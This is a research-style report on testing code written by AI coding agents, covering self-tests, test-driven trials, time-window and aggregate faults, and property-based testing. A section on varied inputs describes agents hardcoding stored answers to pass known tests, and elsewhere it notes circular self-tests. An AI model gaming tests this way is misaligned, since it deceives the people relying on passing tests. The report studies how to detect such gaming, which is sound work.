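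Chen and colleagues also counted statements in the test files of five models, leaving out GPT-5.2 because it wrote so few. The files contained 44,196 statements that printed a value from the running program and 8,796 assertions, about five prints for each assertion. Depending on the model, 52% to 60% of the assertions compared the output with an exact expected value. Another 15% to 20% only checked something basic, such as whether a value existed or had the right type.

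Printing a value can still be useful, because the agent may read it and notice a mistake. But a print statement doesn't check the value, so the agent has to judge whether it is correct. When someone reruns the file later, it will finish without an error even if the value is wrong.

Chen and colleagues changed the instructions for four models and reran all 500 tasks to see what happens when agents write more or fewer tests.

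| Model | New instruction | Tasks solved | Change in input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write a new test file | 359 → 359 | +9.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Write a new test file | 371 → 366 | −3.7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Write no new test files | 317 → 304 | −49.0% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Write no new test files | 300 → 291 | −32.9% |

With the new instruction, GPT-5.2 went from writing no test file to writing one in 93% of tasks, but the total number of tasks it solved did not change. It solved 27 tasks it had previously failed and failed 27 it had previously solved. With only one run per instruction, many of these changes could be due to chance.

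None of the differences in tasks solved was statistically significant, but this doesn't show that the tests were useless. For Kimi K2 Thinking, the results are compatible with anything from a loss of 6.4 percentage points to a gain of 1.2, and Chen and colleagues say their comparisons do not establish equal effectiveness. The agents could also run the project's existing tests under every instruction, so the experiment measures the value of writing new test files, which seems to have been small for these models.

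### Does it help to write the test first?

In test-driven development, a programmer writes a small test, watches it fail, writes just enough code to make it pass, and repeats. Writing the test first ought to prevent the programmer from copying the expected answer from the code's output, because there is no output yet.

*TDD inside the agent loop* reports a trial of test-driven development on three invented tasks of different sizes. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote several solutions to each task, some with test-driven instructions and some without. Claude Opus 4.8 then ranked the solutions without knowing how Sonnet had produced them. Overall, Opus ranked the test-driven solutions slightly lower, and their tests were not clearly better at catching planted faults. The test-driven runs also processed at least three times as many tokens, although many of these were repeats of earlier text, which cost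 less.

Some test-driven runs still produced circular tests. In one, the tests got their "expected" answer by running the same code a second time. The author also points out that watching a test fail proves little unless someone checks why it failed, and here only the agent was watching. The trial was very small and a model did the judging, so it can't establish whether the method helps agents. But it makes sense that writing the tests first would do little about misreadings, since the same agent still reads the specification and writes both the tests and the code.

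### Imperfect tests can still help choose a patch

Two studies give more encouraging results for generated tests. In both, a model wrote the tests from a description of the problem.

In *Otter*, Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to write tests for 449 reported issues from the report and the old code, before any fix existed. For 37% of the issues, the test the system chose correctly failed on the old code and passed on the developers' fix. It cost less than 10 cents per issue.

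Ahmed and colleagues then used the tests to filter patches from 22 systems on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard. They generated five tests per issue and discarded a patch if it failed all five. For the system ranked third, 60.8% of patches were correct before filtering, and 91.9% of those that remained were correct. In the previous section's terms, that is a likelihood ratio of about 7, compared with 1.1 for self-tests in FeatureArc. The comparison is rough because the benchmarks and models differ, but one clear advantage of these tests is that the model that wrote them had not seen the patches.

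The filter rejected about two-thirds of the correct patches. That may be acceptable for someone choosing which patches to trust without a closer look, but it would make the filter a poor acceptance test.

*REAgent* (Kuang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) also used generated tests to improve patches. The system turns an issue into a structured list of requirements, writes a patch and separately generates ten test scripts. If the patch fails any script, the system revises the requirements and tries again, for up to four rounds. It then submits the patch that passed the largest share of the scripts. Even after four rounds, only 31% to 56% of the scripts were correct, depending on the model and benchmark.

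The scripts helped anyway. When Kuang and colleagues replaced them with a language model's assessment, the share of issues solved fell by an average of 7.7 percentage points. With DeepSeek-V3.2 on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the share fell from 46% to 34%. The share of patches that could be applied to the code fell even further, from 83% to 58%. Part of the benefit may therefore have come from catching plainly broken patches, which even an inaccurate test can do.

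Choosing between patches is also easier than accepting one. A test with the wrong expected answer can still help rank patches if better patches tend to pass more of the tests overall. Accepting a patch requires knowing that it meets the specification, and the best of several patches may not meet it.

### Which errors self-tests can and cannot reveal

Self-tests are good at catching crashes, because any test that runs the code will expose a crash without needing an expected value. They also catch slips, where the code does something other than what the agent intended.

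An agent's own tests also work well for catching regressions. For this purpose, the agent can copy the expected value from the program's output, provided that output was correct to begin with. The tests take little effort to run after every change, so they are worth keeping even if they are weak evidence that the work is right.

An agent's own tests can't reveal a requirement it misread or forgot, or a kind of input it never imagined. Writing more tests helps only if it makes the agent reconsider what the program should do. Planting faults in the code can expose weak tests, and randomly generated inputs can reach cases nobody thought of, but catching a misreading requires someone who has read the specification independently. Misreadings are particularly hard to notice in time windows and aggregates, because a wrong total usually looks as plausible as the right one.

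## Why are time windows and aggregates easy to get wrong and hard to notice?

A time window selects the events in a stretch of time, such as the last minute, and an aggregate reduces them to one figure, such as a count or a mean. Rate limits, fraud checks, bills and dashboards depend on windows and aggregates. The constructed example below shows how a program can get both wrong while its tests pass.

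Suppose a firm asks an agent for a function that summarizes a customer's recent activity, with this specification:

> At time t, report the count and mean value of the customer's events with timestamps later than t − 60 and no later than t, in seconds. Events may arrive out of order. A repeated event id counts once.

A correct function can be very short if it keeps every event and goes through the whole list each time:

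```python
def report(events, t):
    recent = {e.id: e.value for e in events if t - 60 < e.time <= t}
    count = len(recent)
    mean = sum(recent.values()) / count if count else None
    return count, mean
```

A program that handles millions of events can't afford to do this, so it keeps running totals, discards old events and splits the work among several machines. Many of the faults below come from those shortcuts. Here is a plausible self-test, in which each event has an id, a timestamp and a value:

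```python
events = [Event("a", 10, 5), Event("b", 20, 6), Event("c", 30, 7)]
assert report(events, 40) == (3, 6)
```

The function above passes this test, and so would a program with any of the following faults.

| Fault | Input that exposes it | Correct answer | Faulty answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts the current calendar minute, not the last 60 seconds | Events at 59 and 61, query at 62 | Count 2 | Count 1 |
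| Includes an event exactly 60 seconds old | Event at 0, query at 60 | Count 0 | Count 1 |
| Includes events later than t | Events at 50 and 70, query at 60 | Count 1 | Count 2 |
| Removes old events only from the front of a queue in arrival order | Event at 50 arrives, then event at 5; query at 70 | Count 1 | Count 2 |
| Removes old events only when a new one arrives | Event at 10, query at 100 | Count 0 | Count 1 |
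| Averages the averages of separate groups | Values 10, 10 and 10 in one group, 50 in another | Mean 20 | Mean 30 |
| Counts repeated ids | Event with value 10 arrives twice, another with value 40 once | Count 2, mean 25 | Count 3, mean 20 |
| Divides by the count without checking for zero | No events in the window | Count 0 | Error |

In the first row, the program keeps a counter that resets at the start of each minute, so at second 62 it has counted for only two seconds. On average, the counter covers half of the last 60 seconds, so if a customer's events arrive at a steady rate, it reports about half the right number. The self-test misses even this large error because all its times fall within the first minute, when the calendar minute and the last 60 seconds contain the same events.

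The queue fault is harder to spot in the code. The program discards old events by removing them from the front of the queue until it reaches one that is recent enough. This works if events arrive in time order. In the table, the event from second 50 arrived first and is still recent at second 70, so the program stops there and never reaches the event from second 5 behind it.

Averaging averages is a common error in systems that split data into parts, called shards, and process each separately. The four values in the table add up to 80, so their mean is 20, but the two shards have averages of 10 and 50, and the average of those is 30. Each shard should return its sum and count so that the program can divide the total sum by the total count. The two methods give the same result when the shards hold equal numbers of events or when all the events are in one shard, as they would be in a self-test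 this small. A tester working from outside usually can't choose the shards, but a few dozen events with very different values will probably expose the error anyway.

Some faults are specific to certain aggregates. A program can keep a sum up to date by subtracting each value that leaves the window, but it can't update a minimum this way. *Streaming Analytics*, a NeetCode programming exercise, has two faults to fix. One is that the program keeps reporting the smallest value after the event it came from has expired.

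### Fixed and sliding windows

The calendar minute is a fixed window, which starts and ends at set times. The specification requires a sliding window, which covers the 60 seconds before each query.

Suppose a service has a rate limit of 100 requests a minute per customer and counts them by calendar minute. If a customer sends 100 requests at 12:00:59 and another 100 at 12:01:00, neither minute exceeds the limit, so the service admits all 200 requests within two seconds. A sliding one-minute window would have rejected the second hundred.

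An obvious test is to send 101 requests at once and check that the service refuses the last one. Both versions pass unless the requests happen to straddle the start of a minute. To tell the versions apart, a test has to send requests on both sides of that moment. The fixed window is wrong if the specified limit applies "in any 60 seconds", but admitting all 200 requests is correct if the limit applies "in each calendar minute".

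### The boundary depends on the specification

The specification above excludes an event exactly 60 seconds old. The NeetCode exercise includes an event exactly one window old, and the other fault there is that the program discards it. For an event at 0 and a query at 60, the correct count is 1 in the NeetCode exercise and 0 under the firm's specification.

Both rules are reasonable, but they can give different totals when someone adds up successive reports. With the firm's rule, reports at seconds 60 and 120 cover every event after second 0 exactly once, while with NeetCode's, an event at second 60 appears in both reports. Including only one end of a window is therefore often safer, though the double counting doesn't show up in a single query.

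Boundary errors can also arise between two pieces of code that each look sensible. The blog post *The ISO Week Bug* (alm0stsurely, 2026) describes a monthly report whose end date was the first day of the next month, which was meant to be excluded. The function that loaded the data included the end date, so the report for December 2025 would also contain results from 1 January. Test data from the middle of December would not have revealed this.

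NeetCode's published solution also removes events only from the front of the queue. With a 60-second window, if events at 50, 5 and 70 arrived in that order, it would count three instead of two. This violates the firm's specification, but perhaps not the exercise's, which doesn't mention events arriving out of order.

### What the specification leaves open

The firm's specification also doesn't define the mean of an empty window. `None`, zero and "not a number" are all defensible, so a hidden test that requires one of them could reject a correct program. But the program must still report a count of 0, which it can't do if it stops with a division error.

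The specification also doesn't define how to handle two events that share an id but have different values or timestamps. The function above keeps whichever matching event comes last in the list.

The specification also sets no limit on how late an event may arrive. If an event from second 50 arrives at second 200 and someone then asks again about t = 60, the answer should arguably change. A program can make that change only if it keeps old events indefinitely, which many systems avoid. Apache Spark, a data-processing system, can drop events that arrive after a set threshold. *ArrivalBench* (Kothari, 2026), a benchmark for programs that process incoming data, treats dropping late events as a fault because its tasks set no such threshold.

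The firm should settle these points before anyone writes the hidden tests. Otherwise the tests should accept every reasonable answer.

### Why ordinary tests miss these faults

The invoice function failed on amounts that looked unusual, such as "$1,250.00". Here each event is ordinary on its own. The one at second 59 exposes the first fault only because the query comes at second 62, just after a new minute has begun.

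The other faults also depend on how inputs relate to each other. The boundary fault needs an exact time gap between an event and the query, the queue fault needs events that arrive in the reverse order of their timestamps, and the averaging error needs groups of unequal size. A test that adds one event and immediately reads the total can't create most of these conditions, whatever value the event has.

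The faults are also hard to notice in use. If a customer has one event every second, a program that includes both ends of a one-minute window counts 61 events instead of 60. Few people would question that number on a dashboard. Errors can cancel out too, so a program that misses one late event and counts another twice still reports the right count.

The mean can be right even when the count is wrong. If the events at 59 and 61 both have the value 10, the mean is 10 whether the program includes one of them or both. If a tester uses the values 1, 2, 4 and 8 instead, every selection of events has a different sum, so the count and mean together show which events the program included, as long as it counted none of them twice.

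### Controlling the clock

The function in the example receives t as an argument, so a test can check any moment without waiting. Many programs read the computer's clock instead. A test of such a program would have to wait a minute for an event to expire, and could easily miss the exact second being checked.

The usual solution is to inject the clock, which means passing the current time into the program so that a test can set it. Dataconomy recommends this for reminders about overdue tasks. A test can start just before midnight, check that a task due the next day is not yet overdue, and then move the clock forward. For a held-out test, the specification has to define how to supply the time.

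Controlling time in a whole product takes more work. *Simulate Users Over Time to Find the Bugs Integration Tests Cannot See* describes how Phoenix did it for an app used by children, parents and tutors. The app got the time from its database, its JavaScript code and a software library. Phoenix stored an offset in the database and made all three add it to the real time, so that changing the offset moved the whole product forward in time. The database was the most awkward to change because a few hundred of its default values called the real clock directly.

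The simulation ran 30 invented learners through 14 days in about five minutes. Before each check, it waited for background jobs to finish, since a figure might otherwise be wrong only because the app had not yet updated it. A separate program, which used none of the app's code, calculated the expected scores and due dates from what the learners had done.

Phoenix reports eight defects in an app whose existing tests all passed. One label stayed at "Overdue" after every student had finished the work. A report covered the wrong period, but only around a clock change. Several defects were screens that showed conflicting information about the same child, and not all eight were window faults. This is one developer's account of one product, so it can't show how common such defects are.

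A test can also be wrong because it misses one of the clocks. Phoenix later sent AI agents through the app in a browser to look for inconsistencies. Two of the agents' ten reports were false alarms, because the browser still used the real time to work out phrases like "3 days ago".

### Days, time zones and clock changes

Calendar days add cases that may never arise with a 60-second window. A specification for today's total has to define which time zone the day follows. An event at 00:30 on 1 July in London happened at 23:30 on 30 June in UTC, the international reference time. If the total is for the London day, a program that groups events by UTC date puts this event in the wrong day and month.

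In London, a local day lasts 23 hours when the clocks go forward and 25 when they go back, so "since midnight" and "the last 24 hours" can differ even at the end of the day.

Clock changes can break the 60-second window too. In autumn, London's clocks go from 01:59:59 back to 01:00:00. Suppose an event happens at 01:59:50 and someone queries the program 20 seconds later, when the clock shows 01:00:10. If the program stores local times without a time zone, the event appears to be almost an hour in the future, so the program leaves it out. Storing timestamps in UTC avoids this, but a test still has to confirm that the program converts them correctly.

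Some date bugs appear only every few years. *DateSAT* (2026), which presents a tool for solving problems about dates, describes two leap-day failures. One contributed to a worldwide outage of Microsoft's Azure cloud service in 2012, and the other stopped petrol pumps in New Zealand on 29 February 2024. Tests that always use today's date could have caught these failures on only one day in four years.

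In *It's About Time*, Tiwari, Chen and colleagues (2025) examined 151 date and time bugs from open-source Python projects, along with their fixes. Mistakes about time zones were the largest contributor, and most of the bugs involved building a date or time value incorrectly. Often the programmer had misunderstood what a library does by default or in an unusual case.

Most of the bugs were within a single function and could be fixed in a few lines. That may be part of why people miss them, since the faulty line can look much like the correct one. But Tiwari and colleagues could study only bugs that someone had noticed and fixed, so their sample would not include wrong totals that nobody questioned. The study also covers open-source projects in general and doesn't measure what coding agents do.

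### What is known about models and agents

No published study appears to measure how often coding agents make time-window mistakes, such as using the wrong boundary or counting by calendar minute. Three benchmarks from 2026 test related abilities. In two of them, language models work out answers in text, and the third runs code the models have written.

*When 1+1 ≠ 2* (2026) introduces CivilTime-Bench, a benchmark on local time that covers clock changes, time zones, the international date line and week numbering. Some of its questions have two correct times because an hour repeats, and others have none because the clocks skip an hour. GPT-5-nano correctly answered 73.2% of 500 realistic questions, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite answered 57.8%. Four small open models scored between 10.2% and 28.0%, and a fifth failed to produce usable answers.

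These models are small or older, and they had to answer without running code. A coding agent can call a date library, so its error rate may be much lower. The benchmark is more useful as a source of test cases. The models made mistakes with Kathmandu's time zone, which is 5 hours and 45 minutes ahead of UTC, and with weeks around New Year. Under the international standard, 1 January 2021 belongs to week 53 of 2020, so a weekly total can easily be assigned to the wrong year.

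Wang, Zheng and Zhang (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Reason about Event-Time Stream-Processing Semantics?*, tested a task closer to the worked example. They gave five models a window rule and up to eight events, some out of order, and asked which totals a program following the rule would report and which events it would drop as too late. Of the models that answered directly when told to, none got more than 34% of the 600 problems completely right. With step-by-step reasoning, the best of these models got 48%. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which reasoned even when told not to, got 85%.

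The models did much better on a version that grouped events by order of arrival, so that none could be late. Wang, Zheng and Zhang conclude that late events are the hard part, rather than windows or arithmetic. That seems only partly right, because three of the models got just 49% to 54% of the easiest problems right, even though those had no late or out-of-order events. The models had a different problem with session windows, which group events into visits that end after a long enough gap. They mostly went wrong in deciding where one visit ended and the next began.

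ArrivalBench is the most relevant of the three because it tests finished code. Kothari asked eleven models to write data pipelines, programs that process each new batch of data and update stored results. Each model attempted each of the 40 tasks five times, and could correct its code twice after seeing how it performed on a fixed set of data. Kothari told them that the code would run once per batch, but not that records might arrive late or more than once.

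Kothari then reran the finished pipelines on the same records, but delivered some of them late, out of order or twice, or restarted the pipeline after a crash. The final results had to match a calculation from the complete set of records. Depending on the model, 86% to 100% of the pipelines had passed on the fixed data, and 7.0% to 79.2% of those now gave a wrong result without an error message.

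The two weakest models often failed even when several batches arrived in perfect order, so not every failure was about timing. Part of the gap also exists because the models weren't told that data might arrive late, twice or out of order. Kothari reran four of the models with a paragraph warning them about this.

| Model | Silent failures without warning | With warning | All failures without warning | With warning |
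|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 52.2% | 35.1% | 67.5% | 54.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 48.2% | 10.5% | 51.0% | 44.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 16.7% | 0% | 21.0% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.0% | 0% | 7.0% | 0% |

"All failures" includes crashes and, for Opus 5, requests that its provider refused. The warning removed the silent failures of the two strongest models, though with only 40 tasks their true silent failure rate could still be as high as 7.5%. For Sonnet 5, the warning mostly replaced wrong answers with crashes, which are usually better because someone notices them.

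The specification in our worked example already mentions late and repeated events, so the figures with the warning are the fairer guide to that example. The figures without the warning are closer to what happens when a customer simply asks for a daily revenue total. An acceptance test for that simpler request can fairly include repeated events only if the customer would agree that the request implied handling them.

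All eleven models handled late and out-of-order records at least slightly better than repeated ones. Four human engineers who tried five of the tasks handled repeated records better, but they produced only 19 pipelines, too few to support a conclusion. The benchmark also has a single author and uses one database system, so the models' pattern may not hold for other kinds of code.

Repeated events change a count or a sum but never a maximum or a minimum, so a hidden test that checks only a maximum or minimum can't detect whether repeats were handled correctly. While building the benchmark, Kothari rejected five deliberately broken pipelines that couldn't fail as intended, and traces the problem to this property.

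How the repeat arrives also matters. In a separate experiment, Kothari told three of the models to insert an event only if its id was not already present. Many of Sonnet 5's pipelines took this literally and checked each new batch only against the stored events, so two copies in the same batch both got in. In one example, the pipeline reported revenue of 675 instead of 425. The same pipeline gave the right total when the second copy came in a later batch, so a test of repeated events should try both cases.

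## How do varied inputs expose hardcoded and narrow solutions?

The simplest way to pass a known set of tests is to store the answers. If an agent has seen ten invoice amounts and their expected results, it can put them all in a table:

```python
ANSWERS = {"$5.00": 500, "$12.50": 1250, "$0.99": 99}  # and seven more

def cents(text):
    return ANSWERS[text]
```

This function passes all ten tests. An eleventh amount, such as "$7.25", isn't in the table, so the function stops with an error. Real tables can be much larger (a later section describes one of 2,900 lines), but they still fail on almost any new input.

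A narrow solution is harder to catch because it computes the right answer for most inputs and fails on the rest, as the earlier invoice function did with commas. Whether hidden tests catch it depends on how many inputs the tester tries and how the tester chooses them.

### How many random inputs are enough?

Suppose a program is wrong on a share p of all inputs, and a tester draws n inputs at random, each independently of the others. One test misses the fault with probability 1 − p, so all n tests miss it with probability

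(1 − p)^n

Sixty random tests will probably catch a fault that affects 5% of inputs, since the chance that they all miss it is 0.95^60, or about 4.6%. They are much less likely to catch rarer faults. A fault that affects 1% of inputs escapes all 60 tests about 55% of the time, and one that affects 0.1% escapes about 94% of the time.

The same formula gives an upper limit on the failure rate of a program that has passed every test. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A program with a higher failure rate would pass all n tests less than 5% of the time. So after n tests without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n, which is 5% for 60 tests and 0.1% for 3,000. The previous section's 7.5% limit for models with no silent failures on 40 tasks is 3/40.

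The limit applies only to the distribution the inputs came from. If a tester draws 3,000 invoice amounts below $1,000 and the function gets them all right, its failure rate on such amounts is probably below 0.1%. But the function could still fail on every invoice of $1,000 or more, because those amounts contain a comma and none of the tested ones did.

The limit also holds only if the agent didn't see the inputs. The lookup table above passed all ten tests, so the limit on its failure rate would be 3/10, or 30%, but its true failure rate is close to 100%.

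### Why uniform random inputs miss boundaries

The windowed count from the previous section excludes an event exactly 60 seconds old. Suppose a program includes it by mistake, and a tester generates events whose ages are whole seconds from 0 to 3600, all equally likely. Only one of the 3,601 possible ages exposes the fault. The chance that 100 events include at least one of that age is

1 − (3600/3601)^100 ≈ 2.7%

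If the timestamps are in milliseconds, the chance falls to about 0.003%.

The tester can hit the boundary much more often by telling the generator to favor it. If each event has a 10% chance of being exactly 60 seconds old and is otherwise random, even 20 events have a 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%, chance of including the boundary. The random events are still useful because they may expose faults the tester didn't think of.

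A weighted sample no longer resembles real use, so the 3/n limit applies to the weighted mixture and not to what customers will see.

### Ways to vary the inputs

Boundary values are one of several ways to make a narrow solution fail. The examples below use the invoice function and the windowed count.

| What varies | Example | What it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary values | Events aged 59, 60 and 61 seconds | A window that includes the wrong end |
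| Random seed | New invoice amounts for each delivery | Stored answers from the last delivery's tests |
| Names | The same events with ids "x7" and "q2" instead of "a" and "b" | Code that recognises the ids in the examples |
| Order | The same events, latest first | Code that assumes events arrive in time order |
| Size | 100,000 events in a minute instead of three | A list that keeps only the last 1,000 events |
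| Combined features | "($1,250.00)", a credit with a comma | Code that handles brackets and commas only separately |
| Sequence of operations | Two queries in a row with no new events | A query that deletes the events it reads |
| Malformed input | "$12.5O", ending in the letter O | Code that drops the letter and returns 1250 instead of the required error |

A seed is the number a random generator starts from, and the same seed always produces the same inputs. A fresh seed for each delivery makes stored answers useless. The tester should record each seed, because nobody can repeat a failing test without it.

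Renaming and reordering take little work because the tester can reuse an existing test and its answer. They are fair only where the specification makes names or order irrelevant. In the windowed count, for example, reordering two events that share an id but have different values could legitimately change the mean, because the specification does not cover that case.

Larger inputs can also show that a program is too slow, but a test should enforce a time limit only if the specification sets one. The number of possible combinations grows quickly as features are added. Ten optional features can be on or off in 1,024 combinations but form only 45 pairs, so testers often start with the pairs.

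Malformed inputs belong in a hidden test only if the specification covers them, for example by requiring an error for an unreadable amount.

### Searching for inputs on which two programs disagree

A tester can also search for revealing inputs automatically by running two candidate programs on the same inputs until their outputs differ. The candidates might come from two agents or from two attempts by the same agent.

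Suppose one program counts events later than t − 60, and the other also counts an event at exactly t − 60. They return the same count for every history without an event exactly 60 seconds old, which is about 97% of histories with 100 uniformly random events. The search can reach the remaining 3% faster by making small changes to inputs it has already tried. For instance, if a history contains an event 61 seconds old, moving that event one second later makes the two counts differ.

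If two programs give different outputs for the same input, and the specification allows only one answer, at least one program is wrong. Someone then has to read the specification to decide which. Matching outputs are weaker evidence that the programs are correct, because both may be based on the same misreading of the specification.

Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, strengthened HumanEval, then a leading benchmark of coding ability, by adding test inputs. HumanEval has 164 small Python tasks with an average of 9.6 tests each. For each task, ChatGPT wrote about 30 new inputs, and a program called EvalPlus then produced about 1,000 more by slightly changing existing ones, for example by adding 1 to a number or repeating an item in a list. Liu and colleagues ran each model's code on these inputs and compared its output with that of a reference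 solution.

The average number of tests rose to 764, and scores fell for almost every model. GPT-4's score dropped from 88.4% to 76.2%, and ChatGPT's from 73.2% to 63.4%. Two open models that had scored no higher than ChatGPT on the original tests now beat it.

One of the programs newly exposed as wrong was ChatGPT's solution to a task that asked for the common elements of two lists, in sorted order. The code sorted them and then converted the result to a Python set, which doesn't preserve order. The elements happened to come out sorted on the benchmark's own inputs, but not when both lists were [6, 8, 1].

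These models are long out of date, but the study also has a result about choosing tests that depends little on them. Liu and colleagues looked for small groups of tests that would do nearly as well as the full set, adding tests to the original ones until the group matched the full set on a chosen measure. A lower score for GPT-4 means the tests caught more of its wrong programs.

| Tests | Average per task | GPT-4's score |
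|---|---|---|
| Original tests only | 9.6 | 88.4% |
| Enough to run the same branches of the code | 11.3 | 86.0% |
| Enough to catch the same planted faults | 11.4 | 82.9% |
| Enough to catch the same wrong programs by other models | 13.8 | 78.7% |
| Full set | 764.1 | 76.2% |

About four extra tests per task, chosen because they had defeated other models' programs, caught most of the wrong programs that 750 tests caught. Tests chosen for branch coverage caught few of them. Keeping the inputs that exposed earlier faulty work therefore seems worthwhile, as long as the agent can't see them. Finding such inputs still took a large and varied set of tests.

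Some of the benchmark's reference solutions were also wrong. Liu and colleagues wrote their own solutions to all 164 tasks, compared the two sets, and found defects in 18 of the benchmark's. One of these rejected 31 December 1999 as an invalid date, an error that none of the original tests had caught.

### Property-based testing

Property-based testing is one answer to the oracle problem. The tester writes a rule that every correct output must obey, and a tool checks the rule on many generated inputs, so the tester doesn't have to work out each expected output. The approach became popular with QuickCheck, which Claessen and Hughes (2000) introduced for the programming language Haskell.

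One of Claessen and Hughes's examples is a function that reverses a list. Reversing a list twice must give back the original, whatever the list contains. Reversing two joined lists must give the same result as reversing each one and joining them in the opposite order. QuickCheck tries each rule on 100 random inputs by default and prints any counterexample, meaning an input that breaks the rule. Claessen and Hughes also test a version of the second rule that mistakenly doesn't swap the lists, and QuickCheck finds a counterexample on the first attempt, with the lists [2] and [-2, 1]. The function was correct and the rule was wrong, so someone still needs to check a failing rule against the specification.

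A generator can also produce inputs that look varied but test very little. Claessen and Hughes tested a function that inserts a number into a sorted list. At first, QuickCheck generated random lists and discarded the unsorted ones. All 100 tests passed, but long random lists are rarely sorted, so most of the remaining lists were very short. In one run, 49 were empty, 32 had one element, and only 19 had two or more. They fixed this by writing a generator that produces sorted lists directly.

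Hypothesis (MacIver and Hatfield-Dodds, 2019) is the best-known Python library for property-based testing. It has ready-made generators for numbers, text and lists, which a tester can combine to generate more complicated data.

When a test fails, Hypothesis looks for a smaller input that still makes it fail. This step, called shrinking, is important because a random counterexample may contain 30 events of which only one matters. As MacIver and Donaldson (2020) explain in *Test-Case Reduction via Test-Case Generation*, Hypothesis simplifies the sequence of random choices that produced the failing input, rather than cutting pieces out of the input itself. It then runs the generator again with the simpler choices and keeps the result if the test still fails. Every smaller input therefore comes from the same generator and follows the same validity rules.

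### A generator and three properties for a windowed count

The following tests check the count returned by `report` in the previous section. They need no table of expected answers and no second program.

```python
from hypothesis import given, strategies as st

age = st.one_of(
    st.sampled_from([-1, 0, 1, 59, 60, 61]),  # boundaries
    st.integers(-60, 3600),                   # anything else
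)

@st.composite
def histories(draw):
    t = draw(st.integers(4000, 100_000))
    ages = draw(st.lists(age, max_size=30))
    events = [Event(f"e{i}", t - a, i) for i, a in enumerate(ages)]
    return events, t

def count(events, t):
    return report(events, t)[0]

@given(histories())
def test_count_is_possible(history):
    events, t = history
    assert 0 <= count(events, t) <= len(events)

@given(histories())
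def test_redelivery_changes_nothing(history):
    events, t = history
    assert count(events[::-1] + events, t) == count(events, t)

@given(histories(), age)
def test_one_more_event(history, a):
    events, t = history
    new = Event("new", t - a, 0)
    expected = 1 if 0 <= a < 60 else 0
    assert count(events + [new], t) - count(events, t) == expected
```

The generator picks a query time and up to 30 events in no particular order. A negative age means the event happens after the query time. Roughly half the ages come from the list of boundaries, so about one event in twelve is exactly 60 seconds old. Every event in a history has its own id, because the case of two different events with the same id is undefined.

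The first property is that the count can't be negative or exceed the number of events. The second is that the count stays the same if every event arrives twice, the first time in reverse order. The third is that adding one event raises the count by 1 if the event falls inside the window and otherwise leaves the count unchanged.

A program that always returned 0 would satisfy the first two properties but fail the third. A program that always reported five too many would satisfy the third, which checks only how the count changes, but it would fail the first because an empty history must have a count of 0. Together, the first and third properties determine the right count for any history without repeated events, since such a history can be built from an empty one by adding one event at a time. Only the second property tests repeats.

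If a program wrongly includes events exactly 60 seconds old, the first two properties hold and the third fails. Hypothesis would normally shrink the counterexample to an empty history plus one new event aged 60 seconds, which makes the fault easy to see.

These tests still cover only what the generator can produce, which excludes fractional seconds, more than 60 deliveries and a second query after time has passed. They also don't check the mean. The constants in the code, such as those in `0 <= a < 60`, come from the tester's reading of the specification, and misreading it would make the test reject correct programs.

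### How well do agents write these tests?

An agent other than the one that wrote the code can write the properties and generators. Jing, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how well agents write them in *PBT-Bench*. They planted 365 faults in 40 real Python libraries and grouped them into 100 problems. Each fault breaks a documented rule of its library, but the existing tests miss it and ordinary random inputs rarely trigger it. An agent counts as finding a fault if one of its tests fails with the fault present and passes without it.

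The agents worked under two sets of instructions. One asked only for a test that would fail on the current library. The other required Hypothesis, listed useful kinds of property and asked the agent to cover the whole documentation. The table shows the average share of faults found by five of the nine models.

| Model | Open-ended instructions | Property-testing instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 76.7% | 83.4% |
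| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.3% | 81.2% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 53.5% | 78.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 64.2% | 61.0% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 50.1% | 42.1% |

Opus 4.8 scored low under the open-ended instructions because it stopped early. It found at least one fault in 97% of problems but every fault in only 12%. It did as well with a shorter instruction to use Hypothesis and cover the specification as it did with the full one, so its gain didn't come from the list of properties. Jing and colleagues suspect that the request to cover everything made the difference, though their experiment can't separate the effect of that request from the effect of using Hypothesis.

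Example-based tests reliably found some faults that property tests didn't. Sonnet 4.6's property tests found 86.8% of the faults in at least two of three runs. Including the faults that its example-based tests found as reliably raised the share to 95.1%. A hidden suite can easily contain both kinds of test.

Jing and colleagues used automatic rules to classify 160 cases in which property tests missed a fault. In 31% of them, the agent had told Hypothesis to discard inputs, including those that trigger the fault. One test required two values to be different, but the fault appeared only when they were equal. In another 31%, the generator's range was wrong. For a cache whose entries expire at a certain second, one agent drew the timestamp from all integers, so the test had almost no chance of trying that second. Both mistakes are in the generator, and the property itself may have been correct.

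The tests were also worse at finding faults that involve a sequence of calls to the library. Across the eight models in the main experiment, they found an average of 51% of these faults, compared with 66% of those that depend on a single condition.

PBT-Bench's main scores leave out false rejections, because they don't penalise an agent for tests that also fail on correct code.

### How often is a failing property a real fault?

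In *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025) looked for unknown faults in real software, where false alarms are visible. They gave an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 the code and documentation of 933 modules from 100 popular Python packages. The agent wrote properties, ran them with Hypothesis, examined each failure and reported the ones it considered genuine. It produced 984 reports at an average cost of $5.56 each.

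Two authors reviewed 50 reports, sampled from the top 80% in a model's ranking. They judged 56% to be valid and 32% to be both valid and worth sending to the maintainers. With only 50 reports, the true share of valid ones could be from 42% to 70%. Of the 21 reports with the top score on a stricter ranking, 18 were valid.

One real fault was in a function that splits a dictionary into chunks, part of a toolkit for Amazon's cloud service. The agent's property was that the chunks must add up to the original. The function returned the first chunk repeatedly, which a test with only one chunk would not reveal. A false alarm came from the property that Easter always falls on a Sunday. A date library's Easter function broke this rule for the Julian calendar, but the maintainers replied that it was working as intended.

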